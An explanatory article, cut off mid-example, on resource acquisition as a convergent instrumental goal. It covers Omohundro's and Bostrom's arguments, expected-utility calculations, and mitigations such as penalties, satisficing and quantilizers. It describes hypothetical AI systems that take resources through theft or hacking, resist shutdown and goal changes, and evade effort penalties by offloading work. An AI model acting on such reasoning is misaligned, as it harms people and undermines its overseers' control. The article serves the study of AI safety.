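# Resource acquisition as an instrumental goal: why open-ended objectives favour accumulating energy, materials and freedom of action

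## Final goals, instrumental goals and the origin of the argument

In the study of artificial intelligence, resource acquisition means gathering things that serve many purposes, such as energy, raw materials, computing power and money. Having more of them helps with almost any task, so a machine would usually have a reason to gather them, even if nobody told it to and it did not value them for their own sake. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed this observation into an argument between 2007 and 2012. They concluded that a very capable machine with a harmless-sounding goal could seriously harm people, without any malice, by taking resources they need.

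### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses its actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) similarly defined an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. He said the same pressures applied to all such systems, whatever their goals and whether they ran on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Saying that such a system "wants" something is shorthand for this pattern of choice and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

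Take a woman who wants to be at her sister's wedding in another city. Suppose she puts the value of seeing the ceremony at 10, of arriving only in time for the party at 6, and of missing the day altogether at 0. A rule of this kind, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it, is a utility function. She cannot pick an outcome directly, though. She can only pick a way of travelling, and travel is uncertain. The bus gives her a 50% chance of the ceremony, a 30% chance of the party alone and a 20% chance of missing everything. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives the expected utility of the bus:

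0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.8

The train gets her to the ceremony nine times out of ten and to the party the other time, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the train. But the train costs £60 and she has only £40.

She now has a reason to find another £20. Being at the wedding is her final goal, the thing she wants for its own sake. Finding the £20 is an instrumental goal, something she wants because it helps her get something else she wants. Her utility function assigns no value to money itself, and if the train were free, she wouldn't need the £20 to get to the wedding.

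In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, developers write a reward function, a rule that scores the system's states or actions, and training adjusts the system's behaviour to raise its score. The reward function may differ from the finished system's utility function, which describes what the system prefers. Even a score that looks right can fail to capture what its author intended. Omohundro imagined a chess machine with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as large as possible, it can increase the counter directly without playing chess. He thought the problem would disappear if the goal referred to games won in the outside world.

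A machine can be described as having a utility function even if nobody wrote one into it. Omohundro based this on an economic theorem that goes back to John von Neumann, which he presented as showing that an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less sure, at least about inconsistent beliefs, because an agent that expects nobody to exploit them, or that refuses all bets, loses little by keeping them.

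### From Minsky's computers to the chess robot

The idea is older than either man's papers. People usually credit it to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his example, a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build the computers it needs for the proof.

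The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* attributes the scenario only "possibly" to Minsky, and in its version the machine converts the whole solar system. A chess version is better documented. In *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, Muehlhauser quotes the engineer Eric Drexler on a conversation he had in about 1990 with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that an infant learns language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. Drexler published this recollection only in 2015, so the wording may not be exact. Minsky had already raised a similar concern in a 1983 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, which Muehlhauser also quotes. He warned that once people write programs that make themselves ever more powerful, a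 slight accident of careless design could lead those programs to put their goals ahead of ours. But he found the catastrophic scenarios hard to take seriously, because he expected developers to test AI systems thoroughly before deploying them.

The best-known example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), which discusses superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. To show that such an intellect need not have humanlike motives, Bostrom imagined one whose sole goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. He later described how a well-meaning team of programmers might create it through a big mistake in designing its goal system, and how it might then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately silly. *Paperclip Maximizer*,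 an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, explains that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that paperclips carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning wars. Bostrom used the example to argue for giving a superintelligence philanthropic goals, and the paper still recommends building one, with great care, as soon as possible.

The 2003 paper does not explain in general terms why machines with quite different goals would end up behaving alike. Omohundro gave such an account in a talk in San Francisco on 9 September 2007 (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). The accompanying paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), names four drives that self-improving systems would exhibit: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Omohundro wrote that the best of these traits could bring peace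 and prosperity, while the worst are typical of human psychopaths. He linked resource acquisition in particular to competitive behaviour and rapid physical expansion.

Omohundro illustrates the reasoning with a chess robot. At the 2008 conference, Ron Arkin had just spoken about the ethics of military robots and had suggested that some of the audience might be wishing he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro then told them that chess machines could be dangerous too. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the fullest version of the example. The robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would help it by buying chess books and hiring tutors. It therefore develops the instrumental goals of getting more of both. It could do so by breaking into computers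 and robbing banks, and nothing in its utility function counts against either.

Omohundro later condensed this into one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if a player aims at good chess and extra resources would improve its game, it should try to get them. This "should" is practical advice with no moral content, as in "you should leave now if you want to catch the train". The same reasoning applies to other behaviour. An unplugged robot can't win games, so a chess robot has a reason to prevent the unplugging. It would also play less chess if its goal were changed to include checkers, so it has a reason to resist that change.

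In his 2008 talk, Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter, and claimed that having more of these helps with almost all goals, not only chess. By 2013 he was also arguing that a system would prefer to acquire resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep others from using them. He thought a system might use methods ranging from trade to murder to get resources that others already held.

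### "Drives" and convergent goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A drive in this sense is what a goal-directed system will do by default, and it involves no inner urge. The counteracting influence could be part of the system's own goals, and Omohundro recommended that designers include prosocial terms in the utility function and that society build laws and means of enforcement to go with them. The chess robot behaves as it does because Omohundro gave it only one goal.

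Bostrom agreed with the underlying idea and credited Omohundro with pioneering work on it, but he disliked the word "drive". In psychology, a drive is an urge that a person feels and can sometimes resist through willpower, and he thought it misleading to suggest that instrumental goals influence a machine in that way. Most people in modern societies, he pointed out, have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, since failing to do so causes trouble that would interfere with much else they want, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to file one. An agent can likewise pursue resources because its goals require them, without feeling an urge to do so.

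Bostrom wrote of "convergent instrumental values" instead, and the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals now goes by the name of instrumental convergence. In his version, there are several things whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discussed five categories:

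1. Self-preservation. An agent that is still around in the future can usually do more for its goal than one that is not.
2. Goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them.
3. Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions.
4. Technological perfection. Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
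5. Resource acquisition. More matter, energy and computing power allow larger projects, and Bostrom argued that with mature technology such basic resources could serve almost any goal.

The thesis is useful for prediction because someone who knows almost nothing about a machine's final goals may still be able to foresee some of its intermediate ones. Bostrom noted that such predictions are limited, since an observer might foresee that a superintelligence would seek resources without having any idea how it would get them.

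Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with a claim about final goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones developers will find easy to build.

If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine clever enough to take over the world's resources would not necessarily be wise enough to see that paperclips are not worth it. The convergence thesis adds that a machine with an odd goal would not limit its activities to a narrow area. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. In many situations, it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, and it would cooperate with people only as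 long as cooperation yielded more decimals than destroying them.

### The argument in steps

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom numbers the steps of the argument, but doing so helps because a reader can accept one step and reject the next. For example, resources might be useful to an agent that never pursues them, and an agent that does pursue them might fail to get them.

1. More resources would allow the agent a better result, by the standard of its own final goal. The chess robot wins more games with more computing power.
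2. The agent sees this. Bostrom held that, other things being equal, the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would help it.
3. Nothing the agent values outweighs the gain. This is where Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted" comes in, since a robot that also cared about property or about people might leave the bank alone.
4. The agent can succeed. Omohundro made his claim about "sufficiently powerful" systems, and Bostrom had mainly superintelligence in mind.
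5. People need the same resources. They live on the land and use the energy, and they are also made of usable matter themselves, a point that Bostrom put in a footnote and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, made famous with a remark about atoms.

Therefore the agent takes resources that people need, and people come to harm, whether or not the agent has any wish to harm them.

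## What a resource is and why more of it is useful

The argument starts from the claim that an agent with more resources could better achieve its own final goal. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a resource and what the agent has to give up to get more.

### What counts as a resource

A resource is anything an agent can draw on for many different ends. Electricity is a resource because it can power a chess computer, a hospital or a paperclip factory. A key that opens only one filing cabinet isn't. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goal can still guess that the agent has a use for electricity, but to guess that it wants the key, they would have to know what is in the cabinet and why that matters to the agent.

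Space, time, matter and free energy pass this test easily, since anything an agent might compute or build requires them. Omohundro described rational machines as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". A machine that seeks wealth and an altruistic one that seeks world peace would use matter and energy differently, but both would need them.

Time differs from the other resources because an agent can't store it. An agent can only gain time by starting sooner, lasting longer or getting more done in each hour. Computing power comes from matter and energy, but it is also a resource in its own right, since planning a route, designing a drug and choosing a chess move all take calculation. Money is useful for a wide range of goals, but only where other people accept it. A thousand pounds will buy electricity, laboratory time or legal advice, but it would be useless to a machine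 alone on an asteroid. Human cooperation is also useful for a wide range of goals because people can do many kinds of work, but they can refuse to help or attach conditions.

Information is harder to classify as a resource. A single fact can be useful for very few goals, as a bus timetable is to someone who never takes the bus, but accurate information about the world in general helps with most goals, and so does the ability to find out more. Unlike a litre of fuel, a fact isn't used up when an agent relies on it, and two agents can use it at once. Self-Aware Systems' *Coopetition in biology economics and AI* (2009), a set of slides from Omohundro's company, accordingly lists space, matter, time and free energy as the physical origin of competition, while treating cooperation as a way of creating value. In one of its examples, a gazelle and its predator compete over the gazelle's meat, but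 both gain by avoiding useless chases.

Whether a thing is a resource can change with circumstances. If the owner of a key can sell it, the key is worth a little money, and money is useful for many purposes. For an agent that could rearrange the key's atoms, it would be a few grams of usable metal. Before nuclear physics, people had little use for uranium beyond colouring glass and pottery.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) define resources more broadly. In their mathematical model, a resource is anything that can let an agent take actions it could not take without it, so technology counts, and so would the key. This definition is enough to show that resources are useful to an agent that has a use for them. The claim extends to agents with very different goals when the resources have many uses.

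### Why extra options cannot lower the best result

Suppose an agent can choose from a set of options A, and that with an extra resource it could choose from a larger set B, which contains everything in A and possibly more. Write V(A) for the highest expected utility that any option in A offers, and V(B) for the highest that any option in B offers. Then:

if B contains every option in A, then V(B) ≥ V(A)

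B contains every option in A, so an agent choosing from B can pick whatever it would have chosen from A and do just as well.

For the woman travelling to her sister's wedding, another £20 would add the train to her options and raise her best available result from 6.8 to 9.6. If the train had been slow and unreliable, with an expected utility of 5, she would have taken the bus anyway and the £20 would have made no difference. Extra resources improve the best available result only when they make possible something better than the best existing option, and otherwise they leave it unchanged.

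Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions, where the resources an agent assigns to a region determine what it can do there. The model assumes that the agent can leave any resource unused, so having more "can only lead to more freedom of action". They admit that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's reasoning obvious.

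The result depends on conditions that can each fail. The old options must stay available. If the woman sells her bus ticket to help pay for the train and then finds the train full, she misses the wedding. Acquiring the resource must also take no money, time or effort, which is rarely true.

Having more of a resource can also be harmful if it provokes a response from others. A traveller known to carry a lot of cash is more likely to be robbed. Omohundro noticed the same problem for machines, where a weak system with a store of free energy gives a stronger one a motive to take it over. Information can be harmful in the same way. Bostrom points out that information never has negative value in the usual formal models, but that these models assume other agents cannot see what an agent knows. A witness to a crime might be safer if she had seen nothing and the criminal knew it. The models also assume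 that the agent does not value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, so they leave out people who would rather not learn how a film ends.

An agent also doesn't always find the best option available to it. A person choosing among ten pension funds may do better than one choosing among ten thousand. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and always picks the best plan, and that a limited system might never discover the plans their theorems describe.

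### When resources cost something

Some ways of acquiring resources return more than they use. Solar panels, for example, eventually collect more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch", meaning a strategy that produces new resources and relies on existing ones without permanently using them up. They consider an agent that doesn't care what happens in some region of its universe and could carry out a cheap lunch there using only resources that its best plan leaves idle. They prove that at least one equally good plan includes harvesting the region. This is a weak conclusion, because leaving the region alone may be just as good. But if the harvest makes possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, every best plan includes some harvesting. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, provided that the gain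 elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

Most acquisitions require an agent to give something up, so it has to compare what it gains with what it loses. The marginal value of a resource is how much one more unit improves the best result the agent can get. It usually falls as the agent gets more. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, illustrates this with the memory a program uses. A programmer with more space can make a program faster by writing out repeated steps in full, or by storing the answers to common questions so the computer doesn't have to work them out again. In the extreme case, the program becomes an enormous table in which the computer looks up every answer. More space never makes the best possible program slower, but each extra megabyte generally saves less time than the one before.

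Diminishing returns might seem to put a natural limit on acquisition. To see whether they do, suppose that an agent's output is 100 times the square root of the energy E that it uses, and that each unit of energy costs c, measured in the same units as output. Its net gain is:

100√E − cE

The marginal value of energy is the rate at which output rises with E, which is 50/√E. The agent should keep acquiring energy as long as this is greater than c, and stop when the two are equal:

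50/√E = c, so E = (50/c)²

If energy costs 5 a unit, the agent stops acquiring it at 100 units, where it produces 1,000, pays 500 and keeps 500. A 101st unit would add only about 4.99 to its output, slightly less than the unit costs. If the cost falls to 0.5, the agent stops at 10,000 units, where it produces 10,000, pays 5,000 and keeps 5,000. It acquires a hundred times as much energy even though its returns diminish just as quickly as before.

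The multiple depends on the assumption that output rises with the square root of energy. If output rose with the logarithm of energy, which flattens out sooner, a tenfold fall in cost would lead the agent to acquire only ten times as much energy. In both cases, the agent keeps acquiring more as long as the cost keeps falling, despite diminishing returns. But if the agent can fully meet its objective, extra energy may add nothing once it has done so.

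The cost c must include everything the agent gives up or risks, such as time, fuel, fines and fights. Laws and supervision can therefore reduce how much an agent has reason to acquire without changing its goal. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources or greater freedom of action could become instrumentally valuable to a system, and that whether this happens depends on the system and the constraints it operates under.

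### Dividing resources and getting them early

An agent with several uses for a resource also has to decide how much to give each one. Omohundro takes two programs that share a fixed amount of memory and asks how to minimise their total running time. If one more megabyte would save the first program three seconds, and losing a megabyte would slow the second by one second, then moving a megabyte from the second to the first saves two seconds overall. Moving more memory keeps reducing the total time until an extra megabyte would save either program the same amount of time. He compares this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressure on both sides is the same.

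Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, an agent gets the most from a resource when the last unit adds the same expected utility in every use. He applies this to the human body: if a slightly larger heart would do more good than slightly larger lungs, a better body would have a larger heart and smaller lungs. He also applies it to memories. A system should keep a detailed record of what it learned from meeting a tiger, because that could save its life, and it should compress or forget experiences that are unlikely to help with future decisions. The principle works best for resources that can be divided finely and have diminishing returns. Splitting steel equally between two bridges, for example, may be the worst choice if a half-built bridge is worthless.

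The principle for using resources well also affects how many resources an agent has reason to acquire. An agent with four separate uses for energy, each with the same square-root returns as before, would put 100 units into each at a cost of 5, so it would want 400 units in all. New uses can therefore raise demand even when the cost stays the same. But acquiring resources takes time and effort that the agent could spend on its goal. A chess robot that spent its whole existence robbing banks would win no games, so at some point it does better to stop acquiring resources and play chess.

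However, Omohundro argued for acquiring resources early, because they can be used for longer and rivals are denied them. If an agent has twenty years to reach its goal, a power station it builds today will supply it for all twenty, but one it builds in five years will supply it for only fifteen. He expected these advantages to lead systems to explore and to try to reach any new region of space first.

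Acquiring resources sooner isn't always better, though. An agent that expects the price of energy to fall from 5 today to 0.5 next year has a good reason not to buy much now. Waiting is especially attractive when technology is improving and no rival is about to take the resource.

### Mature technology and distant resources

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to conclude that a superintelligence with no one to impress would be content with modest resources, perhaps enough computing power to run its own mind and a pleasant virtual world. People don't seem to want unlimited resources. He observes that most of them seek far more than they need to stay alive, but that much of this is for status, mates and influence. His two reasons for rejecting the conclusion about a superintelligence correspond to the two ways in which demand rose in the energy example.

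Having more basic resources is useful partly because mature technology can apply them to almost any goal. An agent could turn them into living things, or into computers that simulate whole civilisations or run its own mind faster and for longer. It could also use them for backups and defences. Such projects could easily require more material than one planet contains.

The other is that technology reduces the effort needed to acquire resources. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that can build copies of itself from the materials it finds. If every probe copies itself once per round, one probe becomes more than a billion after thirty rounds. Bostrom concludes that an agent that launches a single successful probe could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little value to the agent.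 In his example, a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build computers and work out better ways of running that planet.

In this last example, a computer in a distant galaxy can help the home planet only if its results get back there, which takes at least a billion years from a galaxy a billion light years away. He does not discuss this limit, which doesn't apply to an agent that wants paperclips anywhere in the universe.

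### Whether discounting would stop the expansion

An agent might also care less about the future than about the present. Suppose it discounts exponentially, so that each year of delay reduces the value of a resource by the same percentage. Because nothing travels faster than light, its territory can't keep growing exponentially, and the discounting must eventually outpace the growth. Resources it will gain in the very distant future are therefore worth almost nothing to it today. It might seem that the agent would at some point stop sending out probes.

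Bostrom replies that the agent discounts the cost of a future probe as well as the gain. Suppose a probe costs 1 unit to launch and gains the agent 3 units a hundred years later, and the agent discounts by 1% a year. At the time of launch, the gain is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 1.1, so the probe is just worth sending. If the launch is 100 million years away, the agent today gives very little weight to either the cost or the gain. But the discounted gain is still about 1.1 times the discounted cost, so the probe will still be worth sending when the time comes.

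Bostrom's reply shows that the launch date doesn't matter, but the length of the journey does. With a discount rate of 2%, the same gain is worth only about 0.4 at launch, so the agent should never send the probe. Even at 1%, a probe that takes a thousand years to bring in resources would have to bring in more than 23,000 times what was used to send it. The reply includes the qualification "modulo a constant factor", and this delay is part of that factor. Expansion across galaxies therefore makes sense only for an agent that discounts the future extremely slowly or not at all, unless it wants the territory for some other reason.

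### How cheap expansion could be

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate what such an expansion would take. They worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom and thank him for his comments, so their work isn't an independent check on his claim. They address the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is likely to arise elsewhere. They assume that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task.

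"Eternity in Six Hours" sets out a plan that begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power machines that mine the planet, turn the material into solar collectors and put them into orbit around the Sun, where they supply energy for more mining. The paper's calculation allows five years to make and place each batch of collectors. On that assumption, the machines would take Mercury apart in just over 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four. The collectors would then power launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies.

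Each probe carries a replicator, the part that builds copies of itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a mass of 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak tree. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious 1980 design. Most of the probes also need a rocket to slow down when they arrive. The last two columns of the table show how long the swarm would have to devote its whole output to launching probes at every galaxy within reach.

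| Method of slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

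The six hours in the paper's title assumes fusion rockets and covers only the energy for the launches. The longest journeys would last billions of years. With fission rockets and the light replicator, each galaxy requires about 15 millionths of a second of the swarm's output, so c in the energy example is close to zero.

The figures are much less certain than their precision suggests. Energy use rises in proportion to mass, so launching 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams takes almost 17 million times as much energy. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest. Hitting a speck of dust at nearly the speed of light could destroy a probe, so they already allow for sending forty of the fastest probes to each galaxy. If there were ten times as much large dust, it would be difficult even to get beyond the small group of galaxies around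 the Milky Way. But an agent could still find it well worth spending thousands of years on the launches to reach millions of galaxies. The conclusion depends more on whether anyone can build a working replicator, which nobody has done.

### Weak technology and equal rivals

Bostrom allows for two kinds of agent that may have no good reason to expand. The first lacks the technology to collect resources efficiently or to turn raw materials into something useful. A medieval king, for example, would have gained nothing from owning the planet Mercury. Such an agent may do better to use what it has to pursue its goal than to acquire more.

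An agent with rivals of similar power may have nothing left to colonise if it starts late and they have already secured everything within reach. Bostrom adds that even the possibility of powerful rivals complicates an agent's reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

Armstrong and Sandberg draw almost the opposite lesson from rivalry. They imagine civilisations that would all be happy to leave the universe empty. But none can be sure that the others will hold back, and expansion takes few resources, so each has a reason to take the territory first in case another uses it against them. The two views are compatible because they apply at different stages. While a resource is unclaimed, competition is a reason to hurry. Once a rival holds it and can defend it, an agent must also spend resources on a fight to take it. If the fight raises the price of energy in the earlier example to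 50 a unit, the agent stops after acquiring one unit.

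## Open-ended and bounded objectives

An agent that finds energy ever easier to obtain will keep acquiring it only as long as more energy helps it get something it wants. More energy always helps with some objectives, but with others the agent eventually finishes.

### A ceiling on utility does not end acquisition

Write u(R) for the value of the best result an agent could bring about with R units of resources if everything went to plan. Its objective is open-ended if, for every amount R within its reach, some larger amount R′ would allow a better result:

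u(R′) > u(R)

An objective can be open-ended even if some extra resources don't help. A machine with half the wire it needs for its next paperclip gains nothing from another millimetre but does gain from another metre. An objective is bounded if the agent can meet it fully. Once it has done so, more resources can't improve the result, though they may make the agent more certain that it succeeded.

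An open-ended objective doesn't require unbounded utility. Take an agent with this utility function:

u = 1 − 1/(1 + R)

The agent's utility rises with every unit but never reaches 1. Nine units give 0.9, 99 give 0.99 and 999 give 0.999. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI coding systems, compares a measure with a ceiling to an exam out of a hundred: a student can never gain more marks than are still missing, so the gains must shrink towards zero. But they need not reach zero, so whether the agent stops depends on what it loses by acquiring each unit. If acquiring a unit subtracts 0.0001 from utility, the agent stops at 99 units. If it subtracts 0.000001, the agent stops at 999, and if it subtracts nothing, the agent never stops.

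The ceiling does change the agent's attitude to risk. With nine units, its utility is already 0.9 out of a possible 1, so it will refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of losing everything, however large the prize. An agent whose utility is simply R would give up nine certain units for an even chance of twenty or nothing.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be cautious about resources in this way. Such a system would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. If it turned out to be misaligned, with goals different from those its designers intended, people might be able to pay it not to rebel. With the utility function above, a payment of nine units would be enough unless the system rated its chance of a successful rebellion above 90%. But it would still prefer to own everything, so it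 would have no reason to accept the payment if it were confident of winning.

### Sorting the hard cases

Whether an objective is open-ended often depends on its wording. Calculating as many digits of pi as possible is open-ended because the digits never run out, while calculating the first trillion is bounded. Bostrom mentions the digits of pi alongside counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. That count is bounded because the number of grains is finite, even if it takes years. Maximising profit is open-ended, since a firm can always make another pound, but a target of two million pounds this year is bounded if the owner doesn't care about making more. Fetching one coffee is also bounded, because the task ends when the coffee is delivered.

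The objective "cure this disease" could be bounded or open-ended. If it means finding a treatment that works, the agent can finish. If it means ensuring that nobody ever suffers from the disease again, the agent needs laboratories, vaccines and monitoring to guard against its return for as long as there are people.

Whether the objective of using as little energy as possible is open-ended can depend on whose consumption counts. If only the agent's own consumption counts, it can get a perfect score by switching itself off. If the whole world's consumption counts, the agent would need enormous power to stop everyone else from using energy, and it might use a great deal of energy now to shut down power stations. Zero consumption is still a perfect score, but if the agent can never reach it, more resources would help at every level it can reach, so the objective is open-ended by the definition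 above.

### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a small and finite goal might acquire resources without limit. His example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it can keep acquiring resources for further checks.

Suppose that success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, and that after making the clips it sees a 1% chance of a fault it hasn't noticed. Each check, together with any repair it leads to, halves the chance that remains. The first check therefore raises expected utility by 0.005, the second by 0.0025, and check number n by:

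0.01/2ⁿ

If each check carries a penalty of 0.000001, the agent does the thirteenth, which gains about 0.0000012. It stops there because the fourteenth would gain only about 0.0000006. Without a penalty, the agent never stops, because every check is still a small improvement.

The agent would stop at about the same point if each check carried a one-in-a-million chance of annoying people into destroying the clips. Even a very small drawback limits how much this agent checks. Making the drawback of each check a thousand times smaller would lead it to do only ten more. It could still use a lot of resources if each new check needed far more equipment than the last, but it would keep checking forever only if checks had no drawback, or one that shrank as fast as their benefit.

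Bostrom states this condition himself, requiring that the agent face "no relevant cost" and have no alternative action with a higher expected utility. The condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because an agent that cares only about 32 paperclips has nothing else to do once they exist and places no value on the electricity it uses. An agent that also cared about other things would give something up each time it checked.

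A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter suggests that diminishing marginal utility is needed to prevent an AI that has finished its task from using up the world's resources to be really sure. Diminishing returns alone wouldn't prevent this, since each check in the example is already worth half as much as the one before. Something has to make the next check not worth doing, such as the value the agent places on the resources it would use.

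The example also depends on the agent being a maximiser. An agent that aimed only for a 99% chance of success would not run even the first check. Most proposals for limiting resource acquisition either penalise it or stop the agent from maximising.

### Deadlines and discounting

Resources that arrive after an objective's deadline can't help achieve it. If only the state of the paperclips at five o'clock matters, a probe that brings back metal next year is no use, and neither is a check of the paperclips that finishes at six. A deadline therefore rules out the slow expansion across space that Bostrom describes.

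A five o'clock deadline limits what an agent does before five much less than what it does afterwards. An agent that can rent, or break into, a thousand computers in ten minutes has a reason to do so if they would be useful for the remaining hours. A tight deadline can even make the agent less careful, since buying what it needs may take longer than stealing it. The deadline also has to apply to everything the agent values. An agent with the goal of having 32 paperclips ready by five still has a reason to act at six if it also cares whether the paperclips last.

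Discounting later outcomes limits an objective less sharply than a deadline does. It can still make slow investments not worthwhile, such as sending probes on long journeys. Bostrom notes that a very high discount rate would strongly discourage a superintelligence from investing in new technology.

But steep discounting discourages only slow investments. A resource that doubles every day is worth growing even for an agent that discounts by 40% a day, because tomorrow's two units are worth 1.2 units today. Steep discounting also gives the agent less reason to avoid other future consequences, such as fines, retaliation and lasting damage. A short-sighted agent is less likely to colonise a galaxy, but it might well rob a bank if it expects to be caught a month later.

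### Penalties on effort and impact

Designers could also add an effort penalty to the agent's utility function, which subtracts utility for each unit of energy, money or computing time the agent uses. Like the 0.000001, the penalty leaves the 32-paperclip agent with no reason to make a fourteenth check.

The penalty has to be the right size. If it is too small, the agent acquires almost as much as before, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. It also has to cover the right things, because an agent that loses points only for the electricity used in its own data centre can avoid the loss by persuading someone else to do the work or by building a second machine whose consumption nobody counts.

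An impact penalty is broader. It lowers the agent's score for changing the world relative to some baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Taking over a power grid would be a large change, so the agent would incur the penalty whatever method it used. But useful work changes the world too. Curing a common disease would alter millions of lives, so a penalty that treats all changes alike would discourage the cure. If the designers exempt the cure, they must also decide which of its consequences to exempt, such as survivors working, travelling and voting.

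An agent with an impact penalty is still a maximiser, and it might seek more resources to make certain that its impact was low. This would defeat the purpose of the penalty unless acquiring resources counted as impact.

### Accepting a good enough result

Satisficing means accepting any result above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term for behaviour organised around an aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) explains that a satisficer changes its behaviour once it reaches its target range, whereas a maximiser's choices don't depend on whether it has already reached the best option.

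The paperclip agent is satisfied as soon as it has made the clips if its threshold is 95%. At 99.9999% it does fourteen checks, and at 100% it never finishes, so satisficing gives no protection. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* reports a similar result in a different model of choice, where exploration doesn't settle if the satisfaction level is too high.

Even a sensible threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will carry out. The agent could pass the 95% test by making 32 clips and stopping, or by turning the planet into a paperclip-testing laboratory. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in California, describes a related objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising is an extremely effective way to clear a threshold. The satisficer's goal gives it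 no reason to avoid doing so.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) addresses this gap with agents that have a target range for each of several measures and never combine the measures into a single score. An algorithm uses a model of the environment to find plans whose expected totals fall within the ranges, then chooses among them by further criteria, which can include safety. Designers can use these criteria to favour quiet plans. The criteria must also exclude wild gambles, because a target for the expected total doesn't do so by itself. For example, an even chance of 64 paperclips or none meets a target of 32.

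### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses its actions partly at random. It starts from a trusted range of actions, each with a probability, such as how likely a human would be to take that action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the range, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted range. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions in that range.

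Suppose the range consists of a thousand equally likely plans for winning at chess. One of them involves robbing a bank to pay for computers. This plan has the highest expected utility, but it does 1,000 units of harm that the utility function leaves out, while the other plans do none.

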